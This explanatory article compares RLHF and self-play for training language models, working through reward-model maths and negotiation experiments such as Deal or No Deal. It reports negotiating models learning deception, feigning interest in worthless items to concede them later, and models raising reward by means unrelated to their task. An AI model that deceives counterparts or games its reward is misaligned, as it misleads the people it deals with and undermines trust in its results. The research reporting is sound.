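# Training chat models to plan by self-play in games, compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback

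## How human feedback and self-play each train a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and self-play both improve a language model by scoring the text it produces and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In RLHF the score comes from people, who compare replies and pick the better one, while in self-play it comes from the result of a game between the model and a copy of itself. RLHF became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. Self-play is older and became known through board games, first with the backgammon program TD-Gammon and later with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Researchers have only recently applied it to language models that talk, bargain or bluff.

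Researchers are drawn to self-play for chat models because it could teach planning, which means choosing each turn for its effect on later turns and on the final result. A good negotiator, for example, chooses an opening figure with later offers in mind. Standard RLHF rates a reply as soon as the model has written it, while a game produces a result only at the end.

Both methods start from a base model, which has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, an example that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses to show why further training is necessary. All training after pretraining is called post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model being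 trained is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output in a given situation.

### RLHF: from comparisons to a reward

The standard recipe for training a chat model with human feedback dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 and has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers until it responds to a question with an answer. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples in this step.

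Next, people compare. They read a prompt and two or more replies from the model and mark which reply is better. InstructGPT's developers gathered such labels on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

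$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being the rater's choice, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model means minimising the following loss over all labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected:

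$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every reply's score would not change it. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a win in chess means the same thing whatever happened in other games.

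The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes replies to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training pursues this objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from the first step. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is most reliable on text similar to what the raters compared. Without this constraint, training will produce strange replies that score well but that nobody would like. Lambert calls this over-optimisation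 and treats it as the central hazard of the method.

In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt may contain earlier turns of a conversation, but the reply does not affect the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. This is a convention that the mathematics does not require. In the 2017 experiments that founded the field, people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari video games, and raters can also compare whole conversations. But a policy trained in the standard way learns about the later effects of its replies only through the raters' foresight. If raters like a clarifying question because they expect it to help, the reward model learns to favour such questions, but nobody checks whether the question did help.

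By late 2026, RLHF was one of several post-training methods. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule or program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known one or running tests on code. The lecture reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pretraining falls from 67% of compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These figures do not separate RLHF from RLVR, but Lambert describes the big runs as training on about a million environments in which models carry out tasks, so checkable work probably accounts for most of the growth. RLHF is still used for qualities that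 no program can check, such as tone, tact and the form of an answer. Developers often combine the two, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training R1, when it used both verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models.

### Self-play: one model in both seats

A game suitable for a language model is a sequence of turns, each a complete message or move made of many tokens. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the self-play loop for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The games include tic-tac-toe and a tiny form of poker.

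A program keeps the state of the game and describes it in text. At each turn, the model receives that description and a prompt naming its role, player 0 or player 1. It writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program extracts the move, updates the state and gives the new description to the same model, now prompted as the other player. The model receives no reward until the game ends. Player 0 then gets a result $R_0$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and player 1 gets $R_1 = -R_0$. The full record of the game is called a trajectory, usually written $\tau$.

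In self-play, the same set of weights plays both seats, so a single game yields two sets of training data with opposite scores. The update makes the winner's turns more likely and the loser's turns less likely. Any improvement in one seat immediately gives the other a harder opponent. This is an advantage over a fixed opponent, which does not change while the model trains and whose weaknesses the model can memorise. Self-play also removes the need for a stock of problems with known answers, on which RLVR depends. Someone still has to design the game, which Liu and colleagues list among their method's limitations.

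The other player can be an earlier copy of the model. AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to imitate expert moves, then improved it through games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The forum post *Planning in LLMs* describes this history and notes that the imitation stage closely resembles training a language model on human text.

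"Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play" (RLSP), which Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, trains one model to search for answers to mathematics problems and, despite its name, involves no opponent. Where demonstrations of reasoning exist, the model first imitates them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for a correct final answer, which a program checks, and gives a smaller bonus for exploration, in the simplest version just for writing out more intermediate steps. On one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised performance on a standard set of mathematics problems by 23%. RLSP is RLVR with a bonus for long reasoning, so its results are not evidence about games. Ye and colleagues call it self-play because the model generates new reasoning and learns from it, but nearly all reinforcement learning would fit that description. They explain in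 a footnote that the name also alludes to a saying attributed to Einstein about play and research, and to the self-play of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the work, compared it to the way AI mastered chess and Go.

### From a score to a change in the model

RLHF and self-play can share the algorithm that turns a score into new weights. The simplest is REINFORCE, from 1992. For a game it reads

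$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at turn $t$, $y_t$ is the model's reply, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this reply more likely in this situation. REINFORCE multiplies that direction by the score, so a high score moves the weights a large step toward repeating the reply, while a negative score moves them away from it. In standard RLHF there is only one reply, so the sum has a single term, and the reward model supplies the score.

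The trouble is noise. Suppose all scores are positive, as sale prices are. Then every sampled reply gets a push upward, good or bad, and the better ones pull ahead only over a great many samples. The remedy is a baseline, an expected result to subtract from the actual one. A running average will do:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha) R(\tau)$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value in *SPIRAL*, each new result shifts the average by a twentieth of the difference. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it much steadier. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, how much better a result was than expected:

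$$A = R(\tau) - b$$

When a game favors one player, the choice of baseline affects which results count as success. If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a draw is worse than average for that player, with an advantage of −0.4, and better than average for the opponent, with an advantage of +0.4. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each game and role.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which is now common in RLVR, gets its baseline another way. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer competes with its siblings:

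$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also limits how far any one batch of data can move the policy, a method it takes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the original RLHF recipe. PPO needs an extra network to predict expected results, and GRPO saves memory by not using one. GRPO suits games less well than mathematics problems. Eight attempts at one problem share a starting point, but eight games from one opening reach different positions within a few moves, so comparing a turn in one game with a turn in another is not very informative.

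Training can treat each token as an action (the token-level view) or each complete reply as an action (the turn-level view). On the token-level view, each token can have its own advantage, which PPO computes using its extra network. On the turn-level view, every token in a reply gets the same advantage, though the update is still computed over tokens because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *SPIRAL* takes the turn-level view and also uses the result of the game to set the advantage of every turn the player took.

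Self-play can teach planning because the update reinforces moves based on how the game ends. A move on turn two that makes a win possible on turn six receives no immediate reward, but the update reinforces it if the model wins. The update also reinforces a blunder on turn four that the opponent failed to exploit. Only averaging over many games separates good moves from blunders, and longer games require more games to average over.

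### What self-play guarantees

Self-play has a theoretical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games if it reaches a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. One player's gain in these games is the other's loss, so an opponent who departs from equilibrium cannot leave the first player worse off. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) states that the resulting strategy therefore secures the value of the game against any opponent, including opponents unlike any in training. In a balanced game that value is zero, so the player will not lose on average.

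An equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses but does not necessarily take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. It breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which plain self-play may not do. In rock-paper-scissors, if a policy mostly plays rock, its copy learns to favour paper, then scissors does well, and then rock again. Each step beats the current opponent, but the policy goes round in a circle. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the opponent as part of the environment is correct while the opponent stays frozen but fails when both players are learning. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a proof of convergence for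 zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, where both players see everything. It also reports that in games with hidden cards, self-play can oscillate and leave a policy that is easy to exploit.

One remedy is to use the average of all the strategies played during training. In two-player zero-sum games, this average approaches equilibrium if the learning rule has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall against the best single strategy in hindsight shrinks to zero. Averaging is awkward for a large neural network, so recent work tends to stabilize the latest policy instead, by penalizing it for straying from a reference policy. Regularized Nash Dynamics, described in *NashDreamer* (2026), subtracts a KL penalty from the payoff and periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which provably leads to an equilibrium of the original game. A related method that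 keeps its reference fixed has a guarantee only for an approximate equilibrium. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and Clément L., 2025) proves that a procedure of this kind moves closer to equilibrium in every round, and then builds a practical version from standard policy-gradient code.

In practice, simple methods do well. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms across more than 7,000 training runs in five large games, measuring how exploitable the resulting policies were. Specialised game-solving algorithms did not outperform generic ones such as PPO. *EMAgnet* (2026) qualifies this finding by noting that the generic methods ran with strong regularisation toward random play. Liu and colleagues set both KL coefficients to zero in *SPIRAL*, so a language model trained that way has no such regularisation. The proofs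 of convergence therefore do not apply to it, and its strength against unfamiliar opponents has to be measured.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, self-play loses this guarantee, even with perfect training. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one self-play run settles on *a* and another on *b*. Both runs have reached an equilibrium, and a player from either run gets the maximum score against a copy of itself. But when a player from one run is paired with a player from the other, both score 0.

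Language is a convention of this sort. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) states that a model trained from scratch to cooperate through free-form messages "would almost certainly not converge to using English", and it addresses this by tying self-play to human data. Starting from a pretrained model helps because the model already knows English, but the game's score does not reward it for continuing to use English. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that most language tasks are partly or wholly cooperative, so the gap in the theory covers most of them.

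Self-play can succeed even without a theoretical guarantee. Programs built on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, where no general theorem guarantees their performance. MacQueen and Wright suggest that this is because such a game may be close to a set of two-player zero-sum games. They prove that if it is, and if equilibrium play in the whole game is also near equilibrium in each two-player game, a strategy learned in self-play can lose only a bounded amount against opponents it did not train with. Friendly conversation has no evident structure of this kind.

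### How the parts correspond

| Part of the loop | RLHF, standard version | Self-play in a two-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prompt from a dataset | Opening position |
| Length of an episode | One reply | Many turns |
| Other participant | None during training | The same policy in the other role |
| Source of judgement | Human raters | Rules of the game |
| What computes the score | Reward model, an estimate | Scoring function, exact |
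| Restraint on the policy | KL penalty toward the SFT model | Optional; zero in *SPIRAL*, a KL term toward a reference policy in much game-solving work |

The KL penalty in the last row serves different purposes in the two methods. In RLHF, it keeps the policy close to ordinary human language and to text that the reward model can score reliably. In game-solving, it stops the players' strategies from cycling as each adapts to the other. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy works well for preventing these cycles, but it gives no lasting protection against the model's English degrading.

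*Planning in LLMs* instead matches the reward model to AlphaGo's value network, which estimates from a position who will win. The comparison is partly apt, since both are learned estimates. But AlphaGo's developers trained the value network on the results of finished games, so more games could always expose its errors without human labour, whereas a reward model's errors come to light only when people supply more labels. A commenter on the post asked where a language model's improvement would come from. A Go program can in theory become arbitrarily strong with only a simulator, because the simulator contains all of Go. A model trained on another model's approval has no such source, and the commenter expected it to end up producing gibberish that the other model rates highly. On this view, self-play can do for a conversation what it did for Go only if the conversation has exact scoring rules,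 and bargaining over a price is one of the few kinds that has them.

### A seller's two replies

In an invented example, a chat model is selling a used bicycle, and the buyer has just said the asking price is too high. The model could give a conciliatory reply that sympathises and offers to lower the price, or a firmer one that mentions the new brakes and holds the price. Raters who compare the two replies side by side prefer the conciliatory one 70% of the time. When the bargaining is played out, the conciliatory reply leads to a sale at 60 and the firmer one to a sale at 80.

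The reward model is fitted to the raters. Its loss is lowest when the score gap reproduces their 70%, which gives

$$r_{\text{conciliatory}} - r_{\text{firm}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If the policy starts out using each reply half the time, the baseline is midway between their scores. The conciliatory reply has an advantage of about +0.42 and the firm one −0.42, so RLHF reinforces the conciliatory reply. The KL penalty limits this shift. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty uses the conciliatory and firm replies in the ratio $e^{0.85/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, it is conciliatory 70% of the time, as often as raters preferred that reply. The share rises to about 84% with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. No value of $\beta$ makes the firm reply more likely than the conciliatory one, because the calculation does not include the sale price.

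In self-play, the seller's score is the price minus 70 and the buyer's is 70 minus the price, which makes the game zero-sum. The seller scores −10 in the conciliatory game and +10 in the firm one. With a baseline of zero, those are also the advantages, so self-play reinforces the firm reply. When the same model plays the buyer, the signs flip, and training reinforces what it said in the game that ended at a price of 60. If GRPO sampled each reply once and followed each through to its score, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the advantages under both human feedback and self-play into plus and minus 1, so the two methods would push the model equally hard in opposite directions.

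The raters were not necessarily wrong. They may have valued courtesy for its own sake or considered that the customer might come back, and a score based only on the price of one sale measures neither. Many might have chosen differently if they had seen both conversations through to the sale and been told to judge on the seller's behalf.

The firm reply may not keep its lead, because the buyer is also learning and may discover that walking away works. Suppose the seller's only alternative is a dealer who pays 40. If half of all buyers leave when they meet the firm reply, it brings in 80 half the time and 40 the other half. That averages 60, which is no better than the conciliatory reply. Once buyers can walk away, the game is also no longer zero-sum, since a failed deal can leave both sides worse off than a sale at 60. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games then no longer applies.

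## Deal or No Deal: learning to negotiate by self-play

Deal or No Deal is a bargaining game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls by writing to each other in plain English. Researchers at Facebook introduced this version in 2017, and it has become a common test of whether language models can learn to negotiate through play. The game is not zero-sum. The players can write whatever they like, but a program computes the result.

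Each pool holds five to seven objects. Both players see the pool, and each has a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they cannot both score 10 because some objects have value for both. They exchange messages until one decides they have a deal. Each then secretly submits a division of the objects. If the two submissions agree, each player scores the value of what they receive; otherwise, both score zero.

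In one game from 2017, a model and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the model, and everything else was worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The model first asked for everything except the ball, then settled for the two hats, which gave it 10 points and the person 6. If it had taken one hat and all the books instead, it would have scored 5 and the person 4. The 10–6 division is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other division gives one player more without giving the other less. A good negotiator has to reach a deal, find a division that wastes few points, and get a good share of the points.

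### Imitation, then practice against a frozen copy

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues. They trained a small recurrent neural network, a design older than today's large language models, to imitate the dialogues. The network wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

They then made two copies of the imitation model and had them negotiate. One copy learned by REINFORCE, with a running average as the baseline, over 4,086 simulated conversations. The other copy stayed frozen, because when both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. This language drift can happen because two models that change together can give a phrase any meaning, as long as they both act on it. Lewis and colleagues also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning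 updates, which served roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF.

Lewis and colleagues call this self-play, but the model was learning to beat an opponent that never changed. They also tried a method they call rollouts, in which the model plans during the game without any change to its weights. Before each turn, the model drafted 10 possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

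The researchers tested each version against the imitation model and against people who believed that they were playing other people:

| Version | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Games with people that ended in a deal | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
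| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning easily beat its frozen partner, an imitation model, but did slightly worse than imitation against people. Lewis and colleagues report that it outperformed imitation with people, but this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. The imitation model usually yielded, but people often walked away, even though they gave up their own points by leaving. Only the imitation model with rollouts had a better overall score with people than imitation alone, so looking ahead during play helped more than reinforcement learning did.

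The model in the 10–6 game used both methods. It asked for books that were worthless to it and later gave them up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues found many cases of this and describe it as learned deception. It is also the clearest sign of planning in their results, since a false demand helps the model only on a later turn. However, some of this behavior may come from the rollouts rather than the training.

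The frozen partner had learned from dialogues that ended in agreement about 80% of the time. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it accepts two books that are worth nothing to it while the other player takes 8 points. A model that practises against such a partner gains nothing by compromising. Chawla and colleagues therefore trained a new model against one that had already learned to play selfishly, and scored any conversation that reached 20 messages as a failure. In about 100 games per model with people, 9.7% of the new model's negotiations failed, compared with 19.8% for a model trained against the agreeable partner. The two models had similar average scores (5.9 for the new model and 5.6 for the other), but people averaged 6.2 with the new model and 4.7 with the other. The reward was purely selfish in both cases, so the difference came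 from the training partner. The selfish partner was also fixed, and training became unstable when Chawla and colleagues let it change.

Large language models then made it possible to improve negotiation without changing any weights. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), two models haggled over a balloon, with prices between $10 and $20. After each round, another model gave one player three suggestions, which went into that player's next prompt along with the earlier dialogue. GPT-4 kept getting better prices over five rounds but reached a deal less often, the same trade-off as in 2017.

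### GPT-3.5 against itself

Liao and colleagues returned to the books, hats and balls with GPT-3.5 and, in their main experiments, no human dialogues at all. The model started with only the rules in its prompt, and both players were the current model. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model plays 500 games against itself. Each game produces two dialogues, one from each player's side, so there are 1,000 in all.
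2. A program computes the average score over all the dialogues and keeps those that scored above it.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the dialogues it kept, and the next round begins with the new model.

Liao and colleagues ran this method, called filtered behaviour cloning, for ten rounds. It is a coarser version of the advantage-based update because it weights every above-average dialogue equally, whether it scored 7 or 10, and ignores below-average dialogues instead of making them less likely.

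Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, or about 34 out of 500. Its average score was 0.4, so any dialogue that earned at least one point passed the filter in the first round. That round therefore trained the model to complete the game, not yet to play it well. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, earned too few points in preliminary tests to begin this training.

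The researchers also varied what the players wanted. If a player's objects are worth $X$ to that player and the other's are worth $Y$ to the other, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. With $\lambda = 0$ each player cares only about their own points, which Liao and colleagues call the semi-competitive version. With $\lambda = 1$ both receive the total and the game is fully cooperative. With $\lambda = -1$ each gains only by outscoring the other, which makes it zero-sum, as the simpler negotiation game in *SPIRAL* also is. The 10–6 game would have paid 10 and 6 in the semi-competitive version, 16 each in the cooperative one, and +4 and −4 in the strictly competitive one.

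When the model played with a copy of itself, its score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive version and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative one. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 4.3 and 8.8 without this training. Liao and colleagues also collected 1,175 dialogues between models and crowdworkers, who earned a bonus for every point. Training raised the model's scores with people too, from 0.8 to 4.9 in the semi-competitive version and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative one. The cooperative score started higher because people who shared the model's goal helped it, for example by suggesting what to propose. That score peaked before the tenth round and then began to fall.

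This improves on the 2017 result in one important respect, because people could still negotiate with the model even though both sides were changing and it had no human dialogues to keep its language from drifting. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to begin, or that a better language model is less prone to it. They also suggest that a pretrained model may behave more like a population than a single player, because it has learned from text by many people.

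### Why strict competition failed

Self-play failed only in the strictly competitive version, which is also the only version covered by the theoretical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee is weak here because a player who claims every object in every game can never lose, since the worst result is a failed deal worth zero. A sensible player also has little reason to talk, because any information that helps the opponent hurts the player.

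Few games produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues relaxed the filter to also keep dialogues that ended in a valid deal worth zero. The model then learned to reach more deals with a copy of itself. The average score in a zero-sum game between copies is always zero, so to measure progress they had the model play 100 games against GPT-4 after each round. It did not improve by this measure. In preliminary games with people, about 95% of negotiations failed.

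The cause was that the model submitted the objects the other player was to receive instead of its own. Suppose two copies agree that one will take the hats and the other the books. If both submit the wrong share, the two submissions still add up to the whole pool, and the program records a valid deal. But if a person playing with the model submits the correct share, the submissions conflict and both players score zero. The two copies had settled on a private convention, as in MacQueen and Wright's matching game. Their English stayed readable, but the meaning of a proposal had changed. Liao and colleagues blame the shortage of successful games. With so few examples to imitate, a few that succeeded in a strange way could shape the whole model.

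### More deals or better deals

A rise from 0.4 to 5.8 sounds like a great gain in bargaining skill. But a failed negotiation scores zero, so the average score is a product:

$$\text{average score} = \text{share of games with a deal} \times \text{average score per deal}$$

Liao and colleagues report the average score and the share of games that ended in a deal. Dividing one by the other gives the score per deal:

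| Against a copy of itself | Semi-competitive, before | Semi-competitive, after | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Games with a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Score per deal | 5.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Highest possible average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |

In the semi-competitive version, the untrained model rarely reached a deal, but when it did, it divided the objects about as well as the trained model. Its score per deal was between 5.1 and 6.7, a wide range because the published 0.4 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45. Even if the score was 5.1, reaching more deals accounts for over four-fifths of the improvement from training.

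The average score per deal against a copy also cannot show whether the model has learned to bargain harder, because one copy loses roughly what the other gains. Tougher bargaining would raise the score only against a different opponent. Liao and colleagues checked for this by correlating the model's score with the number of training rounds it had completed. Against people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 once they removed the failed games, so the model did not get more out of its deals with people as training went on. Against a copy, the correlation fell only from 0.44 to 0.34, so those deals probably did improve a little, by an amount that rounding the scores could hide.

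Much of what the model learned was how to follow instructions. Before training, it broke the format rules in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones, and 22% of cooperative games ended early after five errors in a row. After training, it made such errors in fewer than 1% of games. The researchers also used GPT-4 to look for messages that misstated the player's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted what the players had agreed. These fell from 27% to 6% of messages in the semi-competitive version. These results support the researchers' view that self-play did not appear to teach high-level strategy or negotiation tactics. The model still had much room to improve, since only 49% of its semi-competitive games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

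In the cooperative version, by contrast, the score per deal rose by about 3 points, and by at least 2 after allowing for rounding. If it had stayed at 10.3, reaching a deal in 91% of games would have given an average of about 9.4. The other 2.7 points, about a quarter of the total gain, came from better deals. The dialogues suggest that the models found these deals by sharing information, because the conversations became much longer and the models often told each other exactly what every object was worth to them. Once both players know each other's values, they can find the best division by giving each object to whoever values it more. This is a real improvement in play, but it needs little planning, because a cooperative player risks nothing by being open. It also worked less well with people. Only 38% of cooperative games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with about 90%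 of those with a copy of the model.

### An early plateau and narrower dialogue

If self-play mainly taught the model to complete the game, fine-tuning on a few good examples should raise its score about as much. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 collection. This alone raised its semi-competitive score against a copy of itself from 0.4 to 5.3, and its score with people to 4.8, almost exactly what ten rounds of self-play had achieved.

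After this fine-tuning, two rounds of self-play raised the model's score to 6.2 against a copy of itself and 5.7 with people, and a third lowered both slightly. When the starting examples came from GPT-4 instead, the semi-competitive score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and then fell to 3.6. In the cooperative version, it rose from 11.0 to 11.7 and then fell to 10.5. Liao and colleagues regard task data and self-play as complementary, which is fair, since the best semi-competitive scores came from using both. But the improvement beyond imitation was modest and ended within about two rounds.

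In the semi-competitive version, dialogues became shorter over the ten rounds and the model used fewer different words. The filter may be partly responsible. Liao and colleagues noticed that models that argued for a long time were more likely to lose track of the negotiation and end without a deal. Those dialogues scored zero, so the filter removed them. It would have removed a patient negotiation that failed at the end along with an incoherent one, and a model trained on the remaining dialogues learns to settle quickly. This is a poor way to teach planning, because planning matters most in long negotiations. In the cooperative version, where players gained by exchanging information, the vocabulary held steady or grew.

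### Stronger models in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 was a weak starting point, and filtered behaviour cloning is a crude method. More recent experiments use better models and full reinforcement learning. The experiment closest to the original question is in *IB-RL*, where Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on the semi-competitive game. They used two separate policies instead of one shared model. Each policy learned by GRPO from its own score, usually playing against the current version of the other and sometimes against an older one. For comparison, they also trained models against a fixed opponent.

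The 9-billion-parameter model trained against a fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a deal in 86.4% of games with that opponent and in 88.4% with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training. The two policies that trained together reached deals in 94.8% and 92.9% of games with GLM-5.2, and in 98.4% and 92.7% with DeepSeek, which was new to them. Training with a changing partner therefore prepared them better for unfamiliar partners, as expected.

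Most of the advantage again came from reaching more deals. On the ten-point scale, the model trained against DeepSeek scored 5.9 per deal with GLM-5.2, while the two policies trained together scored 5.9 and 6.7. With DeepSeek, the first model scored 6.1 and the pair scored 5.8 and 6.2. Better bargaining may have played some part, since one of the two policies got more per deal from GLM-5.2. The comparison does not measure how much either kind of training added, because it includes no untrained Qwen model.

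Models trained against fixed opponents reached deals in only 46% to 56% of games against copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. That explanation fits the model trained against another Qwen, which also struggled with DeepSeek, but it fits the DeepSeek-trained model less well, since that one coped with GLM-5.2. Two hard bargainers may instead have refused to give way, as the selfish models did in experiments by Chawla and colleagues. Even the policies that had trained together reached deals 97% of the time with each other but only about 71% of the time with their own copies, so some of what they had learned worked only with their training partner.

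Drift is still a danger for these newer models. Wang and colleagues also trained a sales model together with a simulated customer. In the full method, each role had its own reward, and the sales model succeeded at least once in three calls with 89.6% of new simulated customers. When both roles shared one reward, this fell to 38.0%, because the pair had learned to raise the reward in ways unrelated to selling. A separate run without older opponents or staggered updates ended up producing repetitive stock phrases.

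A shared reward ($\lambda = 1$) may not be the only way to get cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training 7-billion-parameter models together in games that include dividing objects. Models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment cooperated with their own copies and with models trained on the summed reward, and avoided exploitation by models trained only on their own scores.

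*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) gives the best evidence that the game's score can teach tactics. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO, using only a reward computed from the final deal. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and is adjusted for how good a deal each player could fairly expect. Training raised the average reward from 0.583 to 0.656, close to GPT-5.1's 0.671. To average 0.583 before training, the model must have reached a deal in at least 58% of games, so unlike GPT-3.5 it could already play and had less to gain from simply learning the rules.

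Hua and colleagues found that the change appeared mostly after the other player rejected an offer. In one game, the untrained model valued hats and balls at 5 points each and books at nothing, but accepted a single book after some resistance from the other player. The trained model more often held on to valuable objects and made a counteroffer. Explicit rejections made up at most 3% of the untrained models' actions across the negotiation games they analysed, but about 14% of the trained model's actions in this one. Holding out for a better deal is a simple kind of planning, because it means giving up a certain gain now for a larger one later. But Hua and colleagues present their method as reinforcement learning on outcomes, not as self-play, so the result does not show that a learning opponent is needed.

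A stronger model that already understands the game can learn to bargain better from the results of play, and training with a changing partner makes it more reliable with unfamiliar partners. But self-play itself has not been shown to teach negotiating tactics that work on people. The 2026 experiments measured play in this game against other language models, and in 2017 the method that did best against a model did worse than plain imitation against people.

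## Diplomacy: why self-play needed human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each playing a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, but no promise is binding. They then all reveal their written orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's, and an attack on a defended province usually fails without support. Players therefore need allies, though only one player can win outright.

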